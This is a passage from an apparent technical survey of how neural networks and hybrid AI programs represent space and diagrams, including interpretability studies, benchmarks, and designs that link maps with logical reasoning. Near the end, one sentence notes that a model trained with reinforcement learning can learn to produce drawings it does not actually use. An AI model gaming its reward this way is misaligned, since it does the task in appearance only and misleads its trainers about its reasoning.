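1. **Count the characters.** Several attention heads, which are components that bring in information from earlier tokens, estimate the count. Each multiplies the number of tokens since the last break by about four, the average token length, and corrects for unusually long or short ones. Their outputs add up to a point on a curve that twists through six dimensions and has a place for each count from 1 to 150.
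2. **Find the width.** The model stores the length of earlier lines on a similar curve.
3. **Compare the two.** Another attention head, called a boundary head, turns one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. It responds most strongly when the line is nearly full.
4. **Work out how much room is left.** One boundary head can respond equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model has several, each with a different offset. Their combined response shows that 8 characters remain.
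5. **Decide.** The remaining room and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. With its space, "aluminum" takes 9 characters, so the model starts a new line. If the word were "tin", it would take 4 and fit.

Step 3 depends on how the counts and widths are arranged. To simplify, suppose that they lie on a circle and that each character takes up 2°. A count of 45 is at 90° and a width of 50 is at 100°. If the head turns all the counts forward by 10°, a count of 45 lands on a width of 50, and a count of 55 lands on a width of 60. The same turn therefore detects "five characters left" for lines of any width. If the counts lay along a straight line, the head could only multiply count by width, and the product would keep growing without peaking near the end of the line of text.

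Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. When they replaced the part of the state that held the count with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction about the line break. Removing that part mostly harmed predictions of line breaks and barely affected other predictions. The curve meets both halves of the definition, since distance along it represents a difference in length and the boundary heads use that distance. However, it represents only one quantity, so it is much simpler than a street map.

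The symbol "@@" can disrupt the model's counting. It appears in records of changes to computer code, where a line count may need to start somewhere other than the previous line break. When the researchers inserted it into the passage about aluminum, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

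### A street map and some wrong turns

The street map of Manhattan is a more complicated layout. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and others trained networks on taxi routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The best network chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes looked nothing like Manhattan, and the network did much worse when they forced it to make detours. They concluded that the network was far from having learned the map.

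Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found that it had learned nearly the whole map. A probe could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network had learned the streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct intersection's pattern did so for 76.6% of the streets. The network also uses its record of where the taxi is. When they changed that record to a place beside the destination, the network's next turn could take the taxi to the destination.

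The illegal turns happen because the network's patterns for different intersections overlap, since it stores 4,516 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions. When a route is long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens, and the pattern for a wrong intersection can overpower it. Such situations were very rare in training but much more common in the 2024 test. Strengthening the correct signal made illegal turns much less likely.

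The network clearly has the information in a street map, but it doesn't arrange it quite like one. Whether two intersections have similar patterns depends mainly on whether they allow the same turns, and less on how close they are on the map. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports both kinds of arrangement in small models trained on paths through a grid, one with separate x and y coordinates in the late layers and the other with points clustered by the moves they allowed. Training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it keep the distances that make a map useful for other purposes.

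### What scores and proofs leave open

Language models still have trouble with some spatial tasks. *SpatialText* (2026) tested models of 7 billion to 671 billion parameters on three-dimensional scenes described only in words. The models struggled most to work out how a scene would look from another position. The largest models showed some consistency, while the smaller ones seemed to rely on patterns in the wording. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, which accepts images as well as text, scored 50% on a spatial imagery task. People score about 79%, and the best model in the task's original study scored 36%. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the gap may now be smaller.

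A model with an internal layout can still get low scores like these, just as the Manhattan network made illegal turns despite having a good map. High scores are also possible without a layout, since a model could learn rules for the kinds of question in the test. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) similarly argues that spatial benchmarks mostly measure output and provide little insight into the representations behind it.

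The results in mathematics are much stronger. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of them came with formal code that a computer can check. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a puzzle. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes the proof, which also has a Lean version.

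These results are strong evidence that a system can do advanced mathematics and express it entirely in text and code, but much weaker evidence about the format in which the model reasoned. A mathematician can sketch on a blackboard and then publish a proof without figures, and a model's written proof likewise doesn't reveal whether its internal states were laid out like the objects in the proof. Researchers couldn't tell from Llama's answer "February" that the model had gone through 14, and discovered this only by shifting its internal states.

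### The case for separate parts

One reason to keep a separate part is that a trained network isn't guaranteed to produce valid outputs. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the Othello network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. An ordinary program that applies the rules would give illegal moves zero probability. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01% is much lower because it counts only the network's most probable move. Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves from sudden changes in the internal state. Given one legal and one illegal move, their best detector ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

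This is a good argument for a separate checker. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean is built to catch. But Lean checks formulas, so attaching it to a network makes the system neurosymbolic without adding an analogical format. An argument for two formats would need evidence that some inferences require a checker that works on diagrams, as Hyperproof's does.

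People can also inspect a separate part more easily. They can read an ordered list or look at a block on Hyperproof's board directly, but finding the curve for line lengths took a research team with special tools. Gurnee and colleagues write that their first attempt failed because they didn't know what to look for. Two teams studied the same Manhattan network and came to opposite conclusions about its map. Li and colleagues missed the simple form of the Othello board because they looked for black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". A layout that takes months to find, however faithful, is of little use to someone who has to approve the reasoning before acting on it.

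The third reason concerns unfamiliar cases. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned something like Newton's laws, but its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems.

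They found a similar weakness in networks trained on moves left and right along a line with five positions. Two sequences of moves that end in the same place should lead to the same answer in any new task that depends only on the position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, the type of network that most language models use scored 0.48. A program that stored only the position, as a number, would score 1 because its answers could depend on nothing else.

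This evidence weakens the single-network view more than the taxi routes did. Beckmann and colleagues could trace the illegal turns to a weak signal in an otherwise sound map, but nobody has found Newton's laws inside the orbit network. All these networks were small, though, and each was trained on one narrow subject, so a large general model might transfer what it has learned much better. Hand-built parts also have limits. The ordered list of heights works for any names a program puts in it, but only for questions about order, because that is the only relation its programmer built in.

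## What makes the two kinds of representation hard to join?

Recanati (2004), in *Raisonner avec des diagrammes*, called for renewed interest in systems that combine diagrams and language. A designer who builds the map or diagram as a separate part of such a system has to decide how to transfer facts between it and the part that works with sentences, how to keep the two consistent, and when to use each.

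### A common language or direct links

A program with a map and some sentences could translate the whole map into sentences and then reason in one language, but it would also have to rule out arrangements that the map excludes. Suppose a street has five buildings in a row, numbered 1 to 5. Four statements can list the neighbours (1 is next to 2, 2 is next to 3, and so on), but they are also true of five buildings in a ring, where 5 is next to 1. Five buildings make ten pairs, so the program needs six more statements about the pairs that aren't neighbours, or a rule that excludes them. In *Reasoning with Assertions And Examples*, Kerber, Melis and Siekmann (1993) argue that encoding any example in logic raises this problem, because a programmer has to rule out all the unintended situations that fit the same sentences. They propose a hybrid system instead.

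In a hybrid system, the logical part can query the map while leaving it in its original form. Universal attachment is a general way to do this. Myers (1990), in *Automatically Generating Universal Attachments Through Compilation*, describes attachments as links from logical expressions to data structures and the programs that work on them. When a theorem prover reaches a linked expression, it can run the program and use the result to simplify the expression.

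For example, a programmer could link "is next to" to a routine that checks whether two buildings' numbers differ by 1. Suppose the school is building 2, the bank is building 4, and the prover has the sentence "The school is next to the bank, or the bank has a guard". The numbers differ by 2, so the routine returns "false". The prover then crosses out the first half and keeps "The bank has a guard", without needing the ten statements about pairs.

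Myers (1994), in *Hybrid Reasoning using Universal Attachment*, formalized this as a rule of inference and examined when it is sound and complete. Soundness depends on the attached routines as well as the logic, since a faulty routine can make the prover derive something false. Completeness is harder to achieve. The sentence "Some building next to the school has a guard" doesn't name the building, so a routine that compares two known buildings can't evaluate it. The prover needs a second routine that lists the school's neighbours. If the map doesn't show where the bakery is, the routine must answer "unknown" instead of "false". Myers also found a way to generate new attachments automatically from existing ones, but a programmer still has to write the first set.

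In *Reasoning with Analogical Representations*, Myers and Konolige (1992) combined logical sentences and analogical structures in one framework. It has generic operations on the analogical structures, and inference methods that integrate their contents with the information in the sentences. They tested the framework on extending incomplete maps, and their program solved all the paper's examples automatically.

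The street shows what such a task involves. Suppose the map has all five buildings but labels only the school (building 2) and the bank (building 4). The program also has three sentences: the bakery is next to the school, the bakery isn't at an end of the street, and every building next to the bank has a guard. From the map, the program finds that the school's neighbours are buildings 1 and 3. Building 1 is at an end of the street, so the program writes "bakery" on building 3. It can now read from the map that the bakery is next to the bank, which isn't stated in any of the sentences. It then uses the third sentence to infer that the bakery has a guard.

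Generic operations let the same inference methods work on maps, lists and other structures, but each new kind of structure presumably still needs its own routines. The number of translators can also grow quickly. Translating directly between every pair of n formats takes n(n − 1) translators, one in each direction per pair, while going through a common language takes only 2n. An engineer with state, circuit and timing diagrams needs six either way, but six formats need 30 translators for direct translation and 12 with a common language.

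A common language has to express whatever matters in every format, which makes logic an attractive choice. Myers's approach also uses logic, but it translates only the answers to particular questions and leaves the rest of the map as it is.

### Translating without losing what matters

Another kind of common language describes how representations are built, instead of what they are about. In *Representational Systems Theory*, Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) record each representation as a graph showing its smaller pieces and their order. The formula P(D) = 0.04, for instance, is built from P(D), the equals sign and 0.04. Swapping the first and third pieces gives 0.04 = P(D). Similarly, an area diagram can be built by laying one simpler diagram on top of another.

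A construction space contains the types of piece, the permitted ways of combining them, and all the resulting graphs. Each representational system has three construction spaces. The first covers grammar, the second covers which representations follow from which, and the third covers properties, such as one route on a metro map having eight stops. Because all three spaces consist of the same sort of graph, one set of methods can in principle handle formulas, maps and even rough sketches.

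*Structure Transfer* (Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) adds a calculus for translating between systems. Its rules, called transfer schemas, state that if the parts of two representations correspond in a certain way, then so do the wholes. One schema links joining sets to adding numbers. If two sets with n and m members have no members in common, their union has n + m members.

To translate something, a program starts with a goal such as "find a diagram that depicts this sentence". It then works backwards, adding to the unfinished diagram whatever each schema requires. The paper's main example starts with the sentence "A is contained in B, and B and C have nothing in common". The program has to find an Euler diagram that depicts the sentence, then a new sentence that someone could read from the diagram. The first half goes like this:

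1. A diagram depicts "P and Q" if it depicts P and also depicts Q, so the goal splits in two.
2. To depict "B and C have nothing in common", the program can take a diagram that already has B and add a curve for C that leaves B's region outside. So C is the last curve to add.
3. The diagram without C must therefore depict "A is contained in B". The program can get this by taking a diagram that has A and adding a curve for B around A's region.
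4. That leaves a diagram with A alone, which has no further conditions to meet.

Adding the curves in the opposite order produces the diagram. The calculus records it as a list of zones, each of which is the area inside certain curves and outside all the others.

| Step | Zones in the diagram |
|---|---|
| Draw A | A; outside everything |
| Add B around A | A and B; B only; outside everything |
| Add C outside B | A and B; B only; C only; outside everything |

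For the second half, the program looks for a sentence that states something the diagram shows. Raggi and colleagues require that nobody could have read the new sentence directly off the original one, since otherwise the program could return one of the premises. The schema for "nothing in common" applies again, because A's region also lies outside C's curve. The result is "A and C have nothing in common".

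The zones show why this is a free ride. Three curves can make eight zones, but this diagram has only four. Anything in both A and C would be in the zone for A and C without B, or in the zone for all three. Each premise rules out one of these zones, so the finished diagram has neither. However, the program gets the answer from the list of zones, not from positions on a page. As with Vivid, the program uses a well-chosen data structure where people see a layout.

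If the schemas are correct and the program completes the translation, the calculus guarantees that the new representation has the required relation to the old one. But the program may not complete it, because finding a representation with the same meaning is often undecidable, as Raggi and colleagues pointed out in 2022, meaning no procedure can settle every case. Their method can therefore return a partial translation, which a person may be able to finish.

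The calculus also doesn't determine whether the finished structure can exist. A program could write down a list of zones that nobody can draw with circles, such as the correct list for Lemon and Pratt's four examinations. Raggi and colleagues treat existence as a separate problem, which their schemas solve for the Euler diagram above but not in general. They also offer no strategy for the search, which may be infinite. The calculus applies a known correspondence instead of finding one. If someone supplies the mapping from an atom's nucleus to the sun and from its electrons to the planets, the calculus can translate statements about atoms into statements about the solar system.

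Oruga is a program that implements part of the theory (Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). A user declares the types, the ways of combining pieces and the schemas, and Oruga then searches automatically for a translation, working backwards from the goal. One of its tests was the equation 1 + 2 + 3 = 3(3 + 1)/2. Under one schema, an arrangement of dots represents an equation if it represents both sides, so Oruga looked for one arrangement that it could build in two ways. It found a triangle of six dots. Rows of one, two and three dots give the left side, and treating the triangle as half of a rectangle with three rows of four gives the right side.

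The general version of this picture proves the formula for the sum of the first n numbers, but Oruga's result is only for n = 3. DIAMOND, an earlier program by Mateja Jamnik, who also worked on Oruga, needed a separate proof to get from particular numbers to all numbers. Raggi and colleagues have also used Oruga with Euler diagrams, set algebra, propositional logic and geometry. Oruga doesn't check whether the structure it produces can exist, and its users may have to adjust the search for each task.

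A translation can preserve the meaning and still be useless. Translating a long division problem into Roman numerals, for example, preserves the problem but makes it harder to solve. Raggi and colleagues make a similar point about matrices, grids of numbers that can stand for operations such as rotating a shape. Translating rotations into matrices is worthwhile because computers multiply matrices easily. So a program that can translate still has to decide which representation is worth translating into.

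### Choosing a representation

The designer usually chooses in advance which representation a program will use, and the program very rarely makes this choice while it works. Kurup, Bignoli and colleagues (2011), in *An architectural framework for complex cognition*, argue that this is fine for a fixed task but unlikely to work for a program that faces many different tasks.

People can change representation in the middle of a problem. *Investigating Representational Dynamics in Problem Solving* (Angerer and Schreiber, 2019) studies this with a task in which people imagine folding a sheet of paper repeatedly, each time across the previous fold, and predict the resulting shape. The task is deliberately difficult and loosely specified, so that people have to look for better representations, ranging from mental pictures to symbols. You can probably picture the first two folds, but each fold doubles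 the number of layers, so four folds make 16 layers and ten make 1,024. By then it is much easier to count the layers with a rule than to picture them.

Representational Systems Theory could help automate the choice of representation. Its space for properties can record how long a formula is or how many curves a diagram has, so a program could search for an equivalent representation that is shorter or simpler. To search for one that is easier to use, the program would need a model of how much mental effort each representation takes. Raggi and colleagues were still working on such a model in 2022.

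A model that combines the two would have to take account of both the reader and the problem. Circles suited some of Monaghan and Stenning's students and formulas suited others. In the chessboard and dominoes problem, a program could not tell in advance from the size or shape of a representation that counting the colours of the squares would work better than a picture of the board, so it would probably have to learn this from similar problems.

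A program can also avoid choosing a format by alternating between them. If a diagram would solve a problem in 10 steps and formulas would take 1,000, a program that alternates between the two finishes in at most 20. With k formats, it takes at most k times as long as the fastest would alone, plus the time needed to set them all up. This protects the program from a bad choice among the formats it has, but doesn't help if the right one is missing, as when it hasn't been programmed to consider the colours of the squares.

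### Keeping the parts in agreement

Once a fact has passed from one part to the other, the program has two copies of it. Suppose the program with the height list (a b c d e) has stored the sentence "b is taller than d", and has inferred that b can reach the top shelf because everyone taller than d can. Someone then points out that b and d should be swapped. The corrected list, (a d c b e), reverses three of the ten pairs, and the stored sentence "b is taller than d" is now false.

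Nothing in the program now supports "b can reach the top shelf", but the sentence may still be true, since b may own a ladder. The program therefore needs to record which sentences came from the list and what it inferred from them. AI researchers have built "truth maintenance" systems to keep such records since the late 1970s, and the same method can cover facts that a program reads from a diagram.

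WHISPER and biSoar store each fact once and read spatial relations from the layout when they need them. This is simpler and prevents stale copies, but sentences can still conflict with the layout. If the program also has the sentence "only one person is shorter than d", the corrected list contradicts it. Either the correction or the sentence is wrong, and the program can't determine which without a policy about which source to trust.

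Another problem is that a single diagram usually can't represent "either/or" information. Suppose the program with the street map lacks the fact that the bakery isn't at an end of the street, so the bakery could be building 1 or building 3. The program can leave the bakery off the map and keep the sentence about it, write "bakery?" on both buildings, or draw two maps.

With two maps, the program can conclude whatever is true in both. If the bakery is west of the bank in both maps but next to it in only one, the program can conclude that the bakery is west of the bank, but not that it is next to it. If the program instead marks uncertain places with question marks, it needs only one map but can lose the connections between facts. Suppose a café is on the other side of the school from the bakery. One of the two buildings is then the bakery and the other is the café, but labeling each one separately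 as "bakery or café" would also allow two bakeries.

The states in Bringsjord and Arkoudas's Vivid lose the same kind of connection. Drawing separate maps preserves every connection, but the number of maps doubles with each independent "either/or", so ten of them would require 1,024 maps.

The best compromise seems to be keeping such facts as sentences and splitting into cases only when a question requires it. If a question depends on two of the ten facts, the program needs only four maps. But it has to find out which two matter, which may require a search.

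### Which part works next

In the simplest design, one part is always in control, as the high-level reasoner is in Funt's WHISPER. This makes the program predictable, but the designer has to work out beforehand when consulting the picture will be useful.

A theorem prover can also control the reasoning and call on specialised procedures. Resolution, the standard method of automated proof, combines two statements when one contains a claim and the other contains its exact denial. Theory resolution lets a specialised procedure find less obvious conflicts. For example, "a is taller than b" and "a is not taller than c" are not exact opposites, but a procedure for comparing heights can infer that b is not taller than c, because otherwise a would be taller than c. The prover gets this result in one step, without using the rule that if one thing is taller than a second, and the second is taller than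 a third, the first is taller than the third. Sikka (1994), in *Integrating Specialized Procedures in Proof Systems*, describes C-FOL, a system that can also do some reasoning of this type, and gives results on its soundness and completeness.

Those results don't determine when the prover should call a procedure, which depends on how much work a call takes and how much it is likely to save. In the small geometry example, Gelernter's figure eliminated six of eight subgoals, or 75%. If checking a subgoal takes 1 unit of work and a failed attempt to prove one takes 100, each check saves 75 units on average. If a check takes 90 units, perhaps because the program has to generate a new image, it takes more work than it saves. Myers based her policies for using attachments on experiments with a working system, which seems sensible, though the best policy may change with the subject and the speed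 of the attached programs.

Kurup and colleagues compare two ways to divide the work more evenly between spatial and symbolic representations. Suppose someone throws a brick in a room with a mirror. A program could use a spatial representation to work out whether the brick will hit the mirror, then a symbolic one to work out what happens to the mirror. This requires the program to choose the right representation for each part of the problem. Their architecture, Polyscheme, instead uses several representations at every step and combines their results.

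Polyscheme was tested on planning, language understanding and placing objects on a grid under spatial constraints. On the grid problems, it was compared with SAT solvers, programs that look for true/false values satisfying a set of formulas. A problem can be much larger when written as formulas than when stored as a grid. To place five objects on a 10 by 10 grid, a simple set of formulas uses 500 true/false variables, one for each object in each cell. It also needs 24,750 formulas to say that no object is in two cells at once, one for each object and each pair of cells. A program that keeps a grid in memory, with one position for each object, doesn't need these 24,750 formulas.

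Kurup and colleagues report that using several representations reduced the amount of inference and helped the program handle larger problems, but they acknowledge that the tasks were fairly simple and that combining results at every step is harder than choosing one format. A representation that contributes nothing still takes time, so running all of them in parallel is most attractive when there are few formats and each step takes little computation.

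A program could also learn when to use each part. Current AI models that draw while they reason come closest to this, since reinforcement learning can reward them for drawings that help. But a model can learn to produce drawings without using them, so training has to reward what a drawing contributes, which is hard to measure.

### When the program misreads the diagram

All these designs assume that the program reads its diagram correctly. Bokor and Ferguson (2004), in *Integrating Probabilistic Reasoning into a Symbolic Diagrammatic Reasoner*, point out that real diagrams often contain badly drawn symbols. Even a program that reads each symbol correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, reads all of a 20-symbol diagram correctly only 67% of the time. A conclusion that depends on only five of the symbols is safer, because the program reads all five correctly 90% of the time.

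The effect of an error depends on what the error is. Suppose someone draws the street by hand and joins the label "school" to building 2 with a smudged line. The program has the same sentences as before. If it misreads the line and places the school at building 3, it infers that the bakery is building 2, because the bank is already at 4. It then wrongly concludes that the bakery is not next to the bank, even though every step is valid and nothing looks wrong.

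If the program misidentifies the school as building 5, the only building next to the school is the bank, which leaves no place for the bakery. This contradiction is useful if the program treats it as a sign of a misreading. If the program carries on instead, standard logic lets it derive any statement from the contradiction.

Bokor and Ferguson's remedy is to add probabilities to the recognition of symbols, within a program that otherwise reasons symbolically. With probabilities, a program doesn't have to commit to one reading immediately. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to the school being building 2, 0.3 to building 3 and 0.2 to building 5. The sentences rule out building 5, so the program rescales the other two to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The probability that the bakery is next to the bank rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Having both formats has improved the reading of the diagram,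 but the sentences don't settle whether the school is building 2 or building 3.

When a program is unsure how to read a diagram, the logical part has to carry that uncertainty through every later step. Structure transfer allows this because its schemas can use degrees of truth. For example, if a statement's value is between 0.6 and 0.8, the value of its negation is between 0.2 and 0.4. But giving "the school is building 2" and "the school is building 3" separate values doesn't record that only one of them can be true. Tracking whole readings of the diagram preserves that constraint, but 20 symbols with two possible readings each make 1,048,576 combinations.

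It may be easier to ask a person. A program must record where each sentence came from to keep its two parts in agreement, so it can trace a doubtful conclusion back to the marks it depends on. It can then ask someone to check any unclear marks instead of the whole map.
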